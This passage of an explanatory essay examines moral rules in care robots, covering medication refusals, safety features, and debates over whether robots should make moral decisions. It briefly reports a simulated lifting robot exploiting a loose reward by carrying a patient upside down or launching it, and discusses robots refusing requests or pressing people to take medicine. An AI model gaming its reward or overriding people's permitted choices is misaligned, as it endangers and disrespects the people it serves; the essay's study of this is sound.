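# Moral rules in care robots: when they help and when they harm the people cared for

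## What care robots do, and what acting on a moral rule means

Care robots are machines that help look after people who are old, ill or disabled. Some lift or steady people, some carry things, some watch for signs of trouble, and some mainly talk. Nursing homes, hospitals and private households are trying them out, partly because many countries have too few carers. Much of the work is physical, but some of it involves moral choices. For example, when a person declines a pill, the robot has to drop the matter, ask again, or tell a nurse.

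There is no agreed definition of a robot. *Robotics for Good Care* (2020), an opinion from the German Ethics Council, the country's national advisory body on ethics, draws on an ISO standard that defines a robot as a programmable moving mechanism with some degree of autonomy, meaning that it works from its own sensor readings without a person stepping in. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025), a review of 248 publications, uses a similar definition but leaves out exoskeletons (wearable powered frames), which the council counts as mobility aids. In medical ethics, autonomy means a person's right to run their own life. A robot's independence can conflict with that right, so it is best to keep the word autonomy for people.

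### The kinds of care robot

Moving someone from bed to chair is among the most hazardous jobs that care staff do. Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) describe in *Into My Arms* what they believe is the first such transfer by a humanoid robot without human intervention. The robot, AIREC, lifted a 155 cm training mannequin off a hospital bed and set it down in a wheelchair. The mannequin weighed 15 kg and AIREC can carry at most about 35 kg, so it cannot yet lift most adults. AIREC made few decisions during the transfer, because its control software had learned the movement by trial and error in simulation and the physical robot replayed the result.

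In a cut-down version of the simulated training, the robot was rewarded for bringing the patient's body closer to the chair, with almost no limit on how it did so. In one run it carried the simulated patient upside down by the ankles, and in two others it launched the patient into the air. The full version rewarded movement towards the chair only while the robot kept close hold of the patient, and the researchers chose the points of contact with comfort in mind. These results fit the German Ethics Council's remark that robots can select the means to a purpose, sometimes means that their developers did not expect, but that people choose the purpose.

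Mobility robots leave more to the person. The Korea Times' *Next-gen robots step in to assist Korea's elderly and disabled* (2026) describes an indoor model from Daegu Catholic University Medical Center that crosses 100 mm steps and supports patients on the way to and from the bathroom. Fetching and delivery robots also follow other people's instructions. Global Times' *How large is China's companion robot market?* describes a wheeled humanoid at Shenzhen Nursing Home in southern China that brings necessities to designated spots in residents' rooms, folds clothes and tidies tables. Global Times is state-run, so its report is better evidence of what the robot does than of how well it does it. In *Situated Participatory Design* (2023), researchers studying how a robot might bring older residents a cup of water had a person drive it with a gamepad.

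A robot that monitors people has to separate readings that matter from those that don't. *Robôs cuidadores*, a report by Chen, a journalist at the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, describes a robot that makes the rounds of a care home in Jiangsu province. It checks basic vital signs and alerts medical staff to unusual changes in heart rate or breathing. Somebody had to choose what counts as unusual, and that choice affects how often nurses respond to false alarms.

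Reminder robots raise a subject and wait for an answer. In Durham, New Hampshire, a robot called Stretch 4 rolls into the living room several times a day and asks Brian Marquis, who has dementia and a brain injury, whether he wants to exercise, and he answers yes or no. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) reports that it also prompts him to eat, drink and take his medicine.

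The companion robot ElliQ, a tabletop device with a moving head, has more freedom to act. Origo's *Már a nyugdíjasokat is behálózta a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, says that more than 900 older people have received one free through New York State's Office for the Aging. ElliQ starts conversations unprompted and stores what people tell it, so if a user mentions a sore back, it will ask about it later. Users can mute it with a button. ElliQ also overlaps with other categories of care robot, since Intuition Robotics' press release *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026) lists medicine reminders among its functions. The robot in Akinrintoyo and Salomons' *Co-STAR* (2026) had a larger role. It ran whole sessions of cognitive stimulation therapy, a treatment for dementia, in the homes of nine people, though relatives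 often helped to start a session.

### Safety features, built-in values and moral rules

A lift door has a sensor that stops it from closing on people. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) uses this as an example of a safety feature, a fixed limit that prevents injury without weighing any values. Care robots have many such features. For example, *Assist-As-Needed* (Gangaraju, Inaparthy and colleagues, 2025) describes a medicine helper built on the humanoid robot Pepper, whose route planner keeps a fixed clearance around obstacles.

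A designer can also settle a moral question before the robot arrives. If a robot that helps in the bathroom has no camera, nobody's privacy there depends on the robot's judgement. Gangaraju and colleagues made a similar choice about sound by having Pepper record speech only after the user presses a "Record" button on its tablet. The restriction still applies in an emergency, so someone who has fallen out of reach of the tablet cannot call the robot by voice.

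A moral rule is different because the robot applies it. It is an instruction to weigh or respect a value, such as autonomy, privacy or well-being, when choosing an action. *StretchBot* (2026) describes an exercise coach that runs on a large language model and has a modest moral rule in its written instructions. It must not offer the same help more than once unless the user expresses a new need. The rule protects the person from pestering, but it works only if the robot judges during the conversation whether the last remark expressed a new need, since no designer can make that judgement in advance.

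*Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* describes a rule that governs a robot's movement rather than its speech. In the experiments, a small laboratory robot, the rescuer, predicted whether another robot standing in for a human was heading for danger, and intervened if it could. In some trials the rescuer first called out a warning. If the stand-in replied that it had understood, the rescuer reclassified it from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and let it carry on. This is a crude rule against paternalism, which means overriding a person's choice for their own good.

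Robots like these are early, limited versions of what philosophers call an artificial moral agent. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins define it as a robot that reasons morally about a situation without real-time human input, where the reasoning goes beyond safety and security. *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* summarises an older scheme by the philosopher James Moor that draws a similar distinction. Implicit ethical agents act within moral constraints, while explicit ethical agents can justify what they do. Pepper's record button fits the implicit category. StretchBot falls between the two, since it applies a rule in the moment but did not choose the rule and does not have to defend it. Neither label implies a mind, as Moor reserves free will and self-consciousness for "full" ethical agents. One can agree with the German Ethics Council that only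 persons bear responsibility and still need to know what a robot with a moral rule will do.

A machine can work where lives are at stake without being an artificial moral agent. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give the example of a therapy dog in a home for older people. Its trainers make sure it is safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. They also describe Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and flags a likely heart attack to the operator, who still makes the decision. Likewise, the Jiangsu robot has no moral role as long as it passes on every unusual reading. It would have one if it had to decide whether a resident's wish for a quiet night outweighed the alert. Whether any care robot should have such a role is disputed, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins find the case for it unproven.

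### Principles, duties and care

Most attempts to say which values matter in care start from the four principles of biomedical ethics, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress devised for medical practice. *Implications of Large Language Models for Clinical Practice* describes them as the main tool for teaching and assessing ethical dilemmas in medicine. Respect for autonomy means letting people make their own decisions about their care. Beneficence means doing good, non-maleficence means doing no harm, and justice means treating people fairly. *What helps, what hinders?*, a focus-group study of a robot for group therapy in dementia, sorts practical concerns under these principles. It places respect for people who refuse the robot under autonomy, and the risk of deceiving participants, because a hidden person would be controlling the robot, under non-maleficence. Beneficence covers the hope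 that the robot would be more than entertainment, and justice covers the chance to take part in modern technology. Privacy is not one of the four principles, and the study places the use of people's data and life stories under autonomy.

The four principles state prima facie duties, which bind unless a weightier duty overrides them in the case at hand. For example, a carer ought to respect a closed door, but ought to open it on hearing a fall. The duty to respect the door still matters, which is why a decent carer calls out first and explains afterwards. The principles have no fixed ranking, so which one takes priority depends on the facts of each case. People decide this by judgement, while a robot needs something that a programmer can write down or train. Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability* that the more rules a robot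 has, the more often two of them will conflict, and that a higher rule for settling conflicts helps only in situations that somebody foresaw.

Care ethics holds that good care lies in attentive, responsive relationships, and that applying general principles to a case misses much of it. The political theorist Joan Tronto names four qualities that good care needs: attentiveness to a need, responsibility for meeting it, competence in the work, and responsiveness to how the person receives the care. Kimani (2026), in *Care ethics and the transformation of care*, argues that robots replace these qualities with lesser substitutes, using sensing in place of attentiveness and adaptive feedback in place of responsiveness. Her example is an agitated person with dementia who grows calm beside a robot. The robot has worked as intended, but the person may have lost a relationship with a human carer without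 anyone noticing. Pirni and colleagues, who also work in this tradition, want to keep two principles, autonomy and vulnerability, to guide designers, with the particular relationship still at the centre.

### The medication refusal case

Suppose a robot brings a prescribed medicine at the right time and the person cared for refuses it. Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this case on the public in *Ethics 4.0*. They note that the machine ethicist Susan Anderson and her colleagues had earlier discussed it as a problem for healthcare robots. The situation is fairly likely to arise, since the public is willing to let robots remind people about medicine. In a German survey cited by the German Ethics Council, three quarters of respondents approved of this use.

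Soares and colleagues let the robot accept the refusal, repeat the request, or tell someone. They left out force, which an earlier study by Laakasuo and colleagues had included. In that study, respondents judged a robot that forcibly medicated a patient more harshly than a human who did the same.

| What the robot does | Values it serves | Values it violates or puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the refusal | Autonomy | Beneficence, because the person loses the benefit of the medicine; non-maleficence, if missing a dose does damage |
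| Repeats the request, at once or later, perhaps with reasons | Beneficence and non-maleficence; autonomy as well, if the person learns something useful for the decision | Autonomy, once asking becomes pressure |
| Tells a relative, nurse or doctor | Beneficence and non-maleficence | Privacy; autonomy, if the person wanted the matter left alone |

How these options compare depends partly on what the medicine does and whether the person understands the choice. A missed dose of insulin can do much more harm than a missed vitamin. Under the international code of ethics for nurses, as Soares and colleagues summarise it, patients have the right to refuse any treatment, and nurses should not work against their will. Nurses should also give patients the information they need to make a good decision and consider whether impaired thought or mood has weakened their capacity to decide, so a robot that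 accepts every refusal follows only part of the code.

It also matters what the person and the carers have agreed to. Reporting to a daughter with her father's prior approval is different from doing it behind his back. *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026) covers confusion at home rather than medicine, but it bears on the choice between asking the person again and telling someone else. Ten participants wanted the robot to involve the carer in certain situations, but participants also insisted that it must not add to the carer's load. One wanted it to know whether a person "likes being told or asked".

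A robot with no moral rule still does one of these things. Gangaraju and colleagues gave Pepper three levels of help with medicine: a spoken reminder, then speech with gestures, then leading the person to the bottle and talking them through each step. These levels help with forgetting and confusion. For reluctance, the researchers wrote prompts for the language model meant to keep users "engaged and motivated to complete the task". That aim is reasonable when someone has lost track of what they were doing, but it favours taking the medicine even when someone has decided not to. They have tested the system only in a laboratory, with healthy adults and people who work in or know dementia care, so it is not yet known how the robot would respond to a firm refusal from a person with dementia.

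Outside observers also see drawbacks in each option. Soares and colleagues showed 524 people in Brazil and Portugal short written scenes in which a human or a robot either accepted a patient's refusal or put the patient's health first. Respondents judged accepting the refusal more morally acceptable, and they saw the agent who did so as warmer but less competent and less trustworthy. The respondents were volunteers recruited through social networks and acquaintances, and they were judging a story, so the result is weak evidence about what a patient would want from a care robot.

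### Whether the robot helps and whether the rule helps

A nursing home might buy a reminder robot with a rule to tell the nurse about every refused tablet. If residents are taking more of their medicine a year later, the robot has helped by that measure, but the rule may not have. The reminders alone could explain the improvement, while the rule may have reduced residents' privacy and led a few of them to hide tablets. The reverse is also possible, since a robot that nobody wants in the room could still have a sensible rule.

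To tell whether a care robot helps, we have to compare care with the robot to care without it, and the answer may well be mixed. Leineweber and colleagues found that the literature lists both benefits and hazards on most of the dimensions they reviewed. A robot can make someone less dependent on other people but more dependent on a device that breaks down. To tell whether the moral rule helps, we have to compare the robot to the same robot without the rule. Akinrintoyo and Salomons report that people with dementia completed nearly half of their scheduled sessions, but this measures the use of a therapy robot, not the effect of a moral rule. Soares and colleagues did vary the moral decision while keeping the rest of the scene the same, though with an imagined robot and no patients.

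## Deciding whether a care robot should make moral decisions at all

Philosophers have argued for years about whether robots should make moral decisions, though often about driverless cars rather than care robots. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins examined the reasons that machine ethicists, who try to build ethical behaviour into machines, had given for making artificial moral agents. They found none of the reasons good enough and called for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. *Making Moral Machines*, by Formosa and Ryan, replies point by point. So does *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), in which eight machine ethicists and commentators answer separately and often disagree with each other. One of them, Alan Winfield, thought the moratorium premature because only a handful of laboratory prototypes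 existed. Today a developer can add a moral rule to a language-model robot such as StretchBot by typing a sentence, so the question has become more practical.

Cars and care robots differ mainly in how much time they have to decide. A car that is about to crash has a fraction of a second, and no human can step in. When someone refuses a pill, a care robot can usually ask again in ten minutes, and it may be able to call a nurse. This makes several replies that work well for cars much weaker for care robots.

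### Preventing harm

The most obvious reason to give a robot moral rules is to stop it hurting people. The computer scientist Matthias Scheutz has claimed that morally competent robots are the only way to minimise such harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that we already manage dangerous machines by fitting safety features or limiting where people may use them. For example, we don't use chainsaws in daycare centres. They add that if every machine that posed a risk of harm needed moral reasoning, and harm included leaked personal data, then every internet-connected kettle would need it.

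Formosa and Ryan agree that household appliances need no ethics, but they describe three situations in which a safe machine is not enough: when doing nothing lets harm happen, when the machine has to weigh one person's safety against another's, and when safety conflicts with another value such as autonomy. They add the condition that handing the decision to a human must be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate.

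A care robot can often avoid harm through inaction by following a fixed instruction, such as calling for help when it detects a fall. A nursing home's only robot might have to weigh one resident's safety against another's if both call at once, but a nurse can usually set the priorities beforehand. The conflict between safety and autonomy is harder to avoid. It arises when someone refuses medication, and a robot built only for safety would press the person to take it every time.

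Fabio Fossa, another of the eight contributors to Poulsen and colleagues, gives a starker example. A robot feeds a woman who is very weak from illness but whose judgement is unaffected. She decides to stop eating and let herself die, but the robot keeps feeding her. This is wrong even though the robot never injures her and all its safety features work.

Fossa's example shows that good conduct involves more than safety, but not that the robot has to weigh competing considerations. An instruction to stop and call a nurse when she refuses would be enough. Alejandro Rosas, also one of the eight, thinks such instructions are enough for today's healthcare robots in general, because programmers can work out the ethics in advance and write it as a list of fixed responses, so the robot only has to get the facts right.

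Fixed responses work less well when the stakes vary. Misselhorn (2024), in *Machine Ethics in Care*, compares a device that always calls the doctor after three refusals with EthEl, a medicine-reminder system by the machine ethicists Susan and Michael Anderson. EthEl factors in how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon. The simpler device may call too often about vitamins and too late about insulin, and EthEl's designers meant it to avoid both mistakes. A nurse could achieve some of this by setting a separate limit for each medicine, which is worth trying first. Still, the best answer to van Wynsberghe and Robbins on harm is that a moral rule may be worth having when the same refusal can be trivial or dangerous, depending on facts available to the robot.

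A robot can also have both a moral rule and a safety feature. Adam Poulsen, writing with colleagues, describes a self-driving wheelchair that lets an impatient user take over the steering and speed, to respect their independence. If the user is about to hit someone, the wheelchair locks them out and drives itself again. The safety feature always takes priority over the moral rule, so a mistake in the rule cannot cause a collision.

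### Situations that no designer foresaw

No engineer can predict everything that will happen to a robot in someone's home. Some machine ethicists conclude that a complex robot needs its own moral competence to handle situations nobody planned for. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that unpredictable behaviour matters only where it can do damage. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, could not say what move it would make next, but nobody was at risk because it could only play Go.

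Formosa and Ryan object that we cannot put barricades around care robots. They discuss Robbins's later proposal of "envelopment". A dishwasher, for example, works inside a box, so it cannot hit anyone, whereas a humanoid robot washing up at the sink might. Driverless cars would need roads without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers to be enveloped in the same way, and Formosa and Ryan think the drawbacks would outweigh the benefits.

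Care robots fall somewhere between dishwashers and cars in how easily the situations they face can be limited. A nursing home can limit a delivery robot to a few fixed routes and stops. A robot that talks with someone all day is much harder to limit, since people can say anything to it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's case against building robots that make moral decisions therefore holds for more care robots than Formosa and Ryan allow, but not for companions and general household helpers.

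Even for those robots, the argument from unforeseen situations has a problem, because nobody has checked that the rule gives a good answer in a situation nobody foresaw. The Andersons reply, in Poulsen and colleagues, that a principle learned from clear cases should carry over to new ones, and say they have seen this in their own projects. But they also hold that machines should not act on their own where people disagree about the right behaviour. People have not yet reached agreement about a situation they haven't considered, so by the Andersons' standard the robot should call someone.

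Fossa points out that a machine that freezes whenever it faces a moral question is not really working on its own, and that fewer people would want it. Freezing can also be dangerous if the robot is holding someone halfway out of bed. Designers therefore need to give the robot something safe to do while it waits, such as lowering the person back onto the mattress.

### Public trust and misuse

Some machine ethicists expect people to trust robots more if the robots have moral rules. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask what the public would be trusting. If it is the algorithm, it must be open to inspection. If it is the designers, they need a code of conduct. If it is the development process, that process needs standards and certificates. A nursing home can ask for all of these safeguards even if the robot has no moral rules.

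Formosa and Ryan accept that the argument from trust can support either side. We trust a machine partly because it is predictable, and a robot that sometimes accepts a refusal and sometimes reports it is less predictable than one that always reports. We also trust people because we understand why they act, and a robot with clear principles might be easier to understand. But a moral rule could permit lying, for example to get someone with dementia to take a medicine, which would make the robot less trustworthy. The survey by Soares and colleagues gives another reason for doubt, since respondents put less trust in an agent who accepted a refusal.

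Winfield, writing in Poulsen and colleagues, is sceptical too and wants field trials. He thinks people will trust a robot if it consistently does what they expect, whether or not it has ethical rules. An older person should be able to ask it "what would you do if I forget to take my medicine?" and get a plain answer. This is good advice for designing any care robot, but it is not a reason to add a moral rule.

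Some also argue that a robot with moral rules could refuse to take part in misuse. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that what counts as misuse is often unclear, and that a robot that refuses requests restricts people's autonomy. They give the example of an older person at home who asks a robot to fetch a fourth glass of wine.

Replies to this example differ. Formosa and Ryan say that a relative would usually fetch the drink, because we do not normally force healthy choices on other adults. In the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, Poulsen puts well-being ahead of pleasure, which suggests that the robot should refuse. The Andersons would have the robot refuse and contact the doctor if the doctor had asked to hear about heavy drinking. The philosopher Erica Neely thinks it depends on what the robot is for. If the person has accepted a robot to look after their health, it should probably refuse,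 but a robot that is just a physical aid should bring the wine, as a grabbing tool picks up whatever its owner wants. She adds that in palliative care, a drink that is bad for someone's health may still be good for them.

These people have all thought carefully about machine ethics, and their disagreement over even a glass of wine strongly supports van Wynsberghe and Robbins. Neely herself calls preventing misuse a bad reason to build artificial moral agents, and Winfield warns that hackers could turn the ethical rules to harmful ends. In care, a robot that guards against misuse could easily become paternalistic.

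### Better moral reasoning than humans'

The computer scientist James Gips wrote in 1994 that few people live as moral saints but that a robot could. A robot does not get tired, hold grudges or have favourites. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that we can call a machine a better moral reasoner only if we have a standard to judge it by, and that philosophers have serious objections to every account of how we would know such a standard. They also note that emotions may be a necessary part of moral judgement. They worry that people who hand moral decisions to machines may get worse at making them, which is known as moral deskilling.

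Formosa and Ryan reply with the example of a driver who must hit either a tree or a child. The driver can only act on instinct, while a car might have time to take moral considerations into account, and they argue that we can call this an improvement without settling what moral truth is. This is reasonable for cars, but a carer has time to think, ask questions and ring a colleague when someone refuses a tablet, so a robot's speed is little advantage. Winfield says that the ethical robots built so far are in no sense better at moral reasoning than humans.

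Patience is a more believable advantage. An overworked carer may be rude at four in the morning, while a robot will not lose its temper. But a robot with no moral rules is just as patient, so this is an argument for using care robots rather than for giving them moral rules.

There is little evidence about deskilling. In a paper by Poulsen and colleagues, Poulsen compares the worry to Socrates' fear that writing would ruin people's memories, and Neely says that owning a calculator does not stop her doing arithmetic herself. Formosa and Ryan think the worry is more serious in care than in most other settings, because care work exercises important moral skills and its recipients are vulnerable. If a robot handles every refusal in a nursing home, new staff may never learn to handle one. The home can avoid this by sending most refusals to staff.

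Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also discuss the hope that building moral machines will teach us about morality. Formosa and Ryan defend this hope with some good examples, but it is a reason to study such machines in a laboratory, not to use them to care for people.

### Living at home for longer

The strongest argument for moral rules in care is about independence. Misselhorn argues, roughly, that robots could help people who need care stay in their own homes for longer, but only if human carers do not have to supervise the robots all the time. Because a robot working alone in someone's home will meet situations that matter morally, Misselhorn concludes that it needs some ability to deal with them.

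Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject the last step and point to the therapy dog and Corti, which do useful work without a moral role. Fossa replies, in Poulsen and colleagues, that Corti is the wrong comparison because a human operator still does most of the job. If a task takes moral judgement when a person does it, handing over the whole task also hands over the judgement. This seems right for a robot that manages medicines alone, since it will respond in some way when a person refuses a dose, even if its designers never considered which response is best.

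Misselhorn objects to having the person cared for operate the robot by remote control, because such a robot could not remind them of a medicine they are about to forget. Her objection shows that the robot has to act unprompted, but this doesn't mean it has to weigh values, since an alarm clock can give the same reminder without moral rules.

Having a human on call is a more serious alternative. A robot that can phone a nurse does not need constant supervision and can leave most of the hard choices to her. But phoning her takes away some of the person's privacy, so deciding when to phone is itself a moral choice. Sometimes, too, nobody will answer. Misselhorn's argument therefore justifies a moral rule for the fairly narrow task of judging when something is serious enough to involve another person and what to do in the meantime.

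Misselhorn proposes a robot that would learn how its user ranks different values, but only for people who are physically frail and not cognitively impaired. This would exclude Brian Marquis, the Stretch user with dementia. She says users must be able to override the robot at any time. She also warns that robots could isolate people whose only company is paid carers, and suggests that countries short of carers could let more workers immigrate.

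Some critics think that people who value independence this much have misunderstood care, which always involves depending on others. Misselhorn finds this patronising, and she has a point, because people are entitled to want to manage at home. But their preference does not justify making everyone else live with a robot.

### Whether a robot that cannot care may follow a moral rule

The objections so far are mostly about whether moral rules are useful. A deeper objection is that robots cannot care about anyone or be responsible for what they do. Andtfolk and Estman (2026), in *Social Assistive Robots in Healthcare*, develop this objection from the work of the nursing theorist Katie Eriksson. For Eriksson, caring is a way of being with someone who suffers, out of compassion and a sense of responsibility for them. It also requires what she calls ethical freedom, the freedom to judge what would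 be good for this patient in this situation. Andtfolk and Estman accept that a robot can follow rules that respect privacy and autonomy. But they say it only carries out programmed functions, so it cannot respond to suffering as a carer does or be responsible for the result.

Most machine ethicists would agree with much of this. Misselhorn calls her robots moral agents only in a functional sense, because they process information about moral norms but cannot question those norms or bear responsibility. In Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons say that designers and builders should take the blame for a machine's unethical behaviour. Fossa would rather not use the word "agent" at all. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that calling a robot moral invites people to believe that it might care about them. So a nursing home that buys a robot with moral rules should not tell residents that the robot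 is ethical or caring.

The objection would rule out moral rules altogether only with the added premise that nobody should give a rule to something that cannot answer for following it. That premise is hard to defend. Hospitals have written protocols for when a night assistant should wake the doctor, and the people who wrote and adopted a protocol can answer for it even though the protocol itself cannot. Andtfolk and Estman take a similar view of robots, leaving responsibility with caregivers, designers and institutions. They are happy for robots to help with routine tasks if this gives carers more time with patients.

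The comparison with a protocol is not perfect, because the assistant can notice when the protocol is wrong and break it, which a robot usually cannot do. The objection therefore does count against moral rules for situations where good care depends on seeing that the usual rule does not fit. A robot should not handle those situations alone.

The objection also means that somebody has to answer for each rule. If a robot tells a daughter that her father has stopped taking his tablets, and he is furious, he needs a person to complain to. Formosa and Ryan compare this to owning a dog, since we hold owners responsible for what their dogs do even though owners do not fully control them. Legal responsibility is a separate matter, but a home that cannot name the person who answers for a rule should not use it.

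### What the activity is for

*When Should We Use Care Robots?* (Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, 2015) proposes deciding which parts of care a robot can take over by looking at the point of each activity. An activity is goal-directed if its main point is a result outside the activity, such as the patient's recovery in the case of surgery. It is practice-oriented if its point lies largely in doing it, as when friends meet for a drink to spend time together. Many activities are a mixture, so it helps to describe them in detail and look at each part separately.

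Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe's clearest example is collecting urine samples from children on chemotherapy. The samples can contain toxic drug residues that pass through the skin, and nurses often have no time to put on protective clothing. The child benefits from contact with a nurse, but that benefit does not come from the collecting itself. They therefore describe a hypothetical robot that takes the sample from the toilet or waste bin. The robot starts only after a nurse confirms that she is there, and afterwards she decides whether it should carry the sample to the laboratory or analyse it itself. The nurse avoids the toxins, keeps her contact with the child and remains responsible for the test.

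Lifting is more difficult because its parts cannot be separated. The same movement that gets someone into a wheelchair also lets the carer make eye contact, notice changes in the person's condition and build trust. Some people value this, while others see lifting as transport and would rather have a machine. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe think both views are legitimate and would mostly leave the choice to the person being lifted, though they accept that nursing homes cannot grant every wish. They also worry that once a home has paid for lifting robots, it may stop offering human help to residents who prefer it.

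A robot does not need a moral rule to lift someone. A human can ask the person beforehand how they want to be lifted, and the robot needs force limits and a way to stop. It should not weigh dignity against efficiency during the lift.

Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe do not analyze reminders in detail, but their method suits them well. A reminder is mainly meant to help the person remember, and a machine can do that. A nurse who brings tablets may also notice that someone is unsteady or in low spirits, so a care home that automates reminders should keep the nurse's visits. If the person refuses, the activity changes, because somebody needs to find out why. A good conversation about the refusal shows respect for the person whatever they decide. A robot can report the refusal, but it is less suited to that conversation.

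Comforting is mostly practice-oriented, because part of what comforts someone who is crying is that another person has noticed and come to sit with them. A robot may still calm them down, and some people will be glad of it when nobody else is awake. Rosas, in Poulsen and colleagues, suggests that a robot meant to make patients feel cared for might need its own moral reasoning as well as imitated emotions. He does not consider the imitation deceptive as long as the robot really follows ethical principles. The Andersons disagree, and think it is wrong to fool vulnerable people into believing that a robot has feelings for them.

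Formosa and Ryan see no harm in a robot's pretended feelings if people know at some level that they are pretence, but they make an exception for young children, who may not understand this. The same exception should apply to people with dementia who cannot keep it in mind. A moral rule would not solve this problem, because they need a person. A robot can usually best help someone in distress by fetching a person and, if they like having it around, keeping them company until that person arrives.

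### A test for each task

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think people who want moral machines should have to justify them. Poulsen wants some care robots to have moral rules, but also says safe design should come first. The questions below follow that order, so a moral rule comes up only when simpler options have failed. They apply to one part of a task at a time, since "helping with medicine" can include a reminder, a conversation and a phone call.

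1. Does the person cared for want a human to do this part? If so, a human should do it, and the robot should act only on direct command, for example to carry something.
2. Is injury the only thing that can go wrong? If so, use a safety feature, or keep the robot away from places where it could injure someone.
3. If values conflict, can a suitable human decide in time, without much loss of privacy or peace for the person? If so, the robot should refer the decision to that human.
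4. If not, have the person and their carers agreed on what the robot should do, and can the robot reliably detect the facts that matter? If the answer to both is yes, use a moral rule for this part of the task only. The person must be able to override it, safety features must take priority over it, and a named human must answer for it.
5. If the answer to either is no, leave this part to humans, even if the robot becomes less useful.

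Suppose a robot reminds a clear-minded man with diabetes to take his medicines. He is happy with this, and the robot can hardly injure him, so ordinary safety features are enough. If he refuses a vitamin, the loss of privacy from a call to the nurse would outweigh the vitamin's benefit. He can agree in advance that the robot will drop the subject, which is a very simple moral rule. If he refuses insulin, the robot should phone the nurse, provided he has agreed to this. If she does not answer, the robot needs a rule for what to do while it waits. It might explain the risk once, try a second number and then stop asking him.

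Now suppose a woman with advanced dementia refuses the same insulin. She may not be able to make such an agreement, and the robot cannot reliably tell whether she has understood the risk. A human should handle each refusal, and if nobody can be on call, she should not rely on a robot for her insulin.

The robot should bring the fourth glass of wine unless the person has agreed to some other arrangement. If the doctor is worried about the drinking, she can talk to her patient about it herself.

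## Choosing whose values the rules should express

A robot that stops reminding someone to take a vitamin but phones the nurse when they skip their insulin acts on somebody's view of how much health matters compared with being left in peace. Designers could take that view from ethicists, from the general public, or from the person cared for and the relatives and staff around them. Researchers have tried all three, and the answers differ enough that the choice matters.

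### Ethicists

Ethicists know the arguments on both sides of a hard case, and they notice when a set of rules contradicts itself. They can also defend someone whose wishes are unpopular, whereas in a poll the majority would outvote that person. The Andersons relied on ethicists' judgement for EthEl, starting from cases in which ethicists agree on the right answer.

Many cases are less clear. People who work on machine ethics can disagree about even a small request, as the argument over the fourth glass of wine shows. Ethical theory does not settle such arguments either. Researchers have tried to derive rules for robots from utilitarianism (roughly, do whatever produces the most well-being), Kant's ethics of duty and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They mostly ended up with instructions too vague or too inconsistent to program.

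Misselhorn defends moral robots for the sake of people's autonomy at home, and this points to a deeper objection to letting ethical experts set the robot's priorities. If experts decide how the robot ranks health against privacy, a woman who cares more about her privacy than they do can stay at home but has to live by their priorities. This would be a problem even if the experts all agreed, because the question is how she wants to live. Misselhorn's alternative is a robot that learns its user's ranking.

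The objection is convincing for matters that mainly affect the woman. It is weaker where a rule affects a night nurse or another resident, because her own ranking can't determine what the robot owes them. Experts are also still useful for tasks such as explaining what a missed dose does and spotting rules that conflict.

ACCOMPANY, a European project that developed a companion robot for older people, checked its ethicists' judgments against the views of older people and carers. The ethicists first proposed six values: autonomy, independence, safety, privacy, social connectedness and enablement, which means helping people regain everyday abilities. They argued that autonomy should take priority when these values conflict. The participants then discussed difficult cases with the researchers, without seeing the ranking. They largely agreed about autonomy but gave safety more weight than the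 ethicists had. They added no new values, but this is weak evidence that the list was complete, because the ethicists had written the cases around it.

### The general public

The public pays for care, and many people will need it one day, so they have some claim to a say in the rules. A rule taken from a survey is also easy to inspect and criticise, unlike one implicit in a trained model.

If people judge robots as they judge human carers, designers could copy the norms of nursing and do much less asking about which values people want robots to follow. Vanderelst, Jorgenson and Willems (2023), in *Are Robots to be Created in Our Own Image?*, tested this in a series of surveys with different samples and methods. They found little evidence that people hold robots and human caregivers to different ethical standards, and concluded that existing norms between humans can serve as the model for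 robots. The surveys don't prove that the standards are the same, but they make nursing norms a reasonable place to start.

The experiment by Soares and colleagues, in which a nurse or a robot responds to a patient's refusal of medicine, partly supports this. Each participant read one of eight versions of the story. The patient, Mrs M., has no cognitive problems but finds the medicine unpleasant. The carer, Lena, stresses either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it, and then either respects the refusal or tells Mrs M. that she will have to take it. On a seven-point scale, average moral acceptance was 5.16 when Lena respected the refusal and 4.54 when she overrode it. Whether Lena was a human or a robot made no significant difference to these ratings.

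Participants did hold the human Lena more morally responsible than the robot, with ratings of 4.44 and 3.30. People may also judge force differently when a robot uses it, given what Laakasuo and colleagues found about forced medication. A designer can therefore borrow nursing's norms for asking and informing, but should not assume that people will let a robot do everything they would let a nurse do.

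A designer who asked only which robot people would trust would choose the opposite rule from one who asked which behaviour was acceptable. The respectful Lena scored much higher on warmth (4.88 against 3.39) but slightly lower on competence and trust. Both versions scored above the midpoint of 4 on acceptance, so participants leaned towards accepting even the Lena who overrode the refusal.

### A survey that produced five rules

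Two of the researchers behind the study of robots and human caregivers had earlier tried to get a robot's rules directly from a survey. They recruited respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They kept responses from 223 of the 304 people who finished the questionnaire, excluding anyone who failed a check question and anyone whose internet address was outside the United States or appeared more than once. The median age of these 223 was 34.

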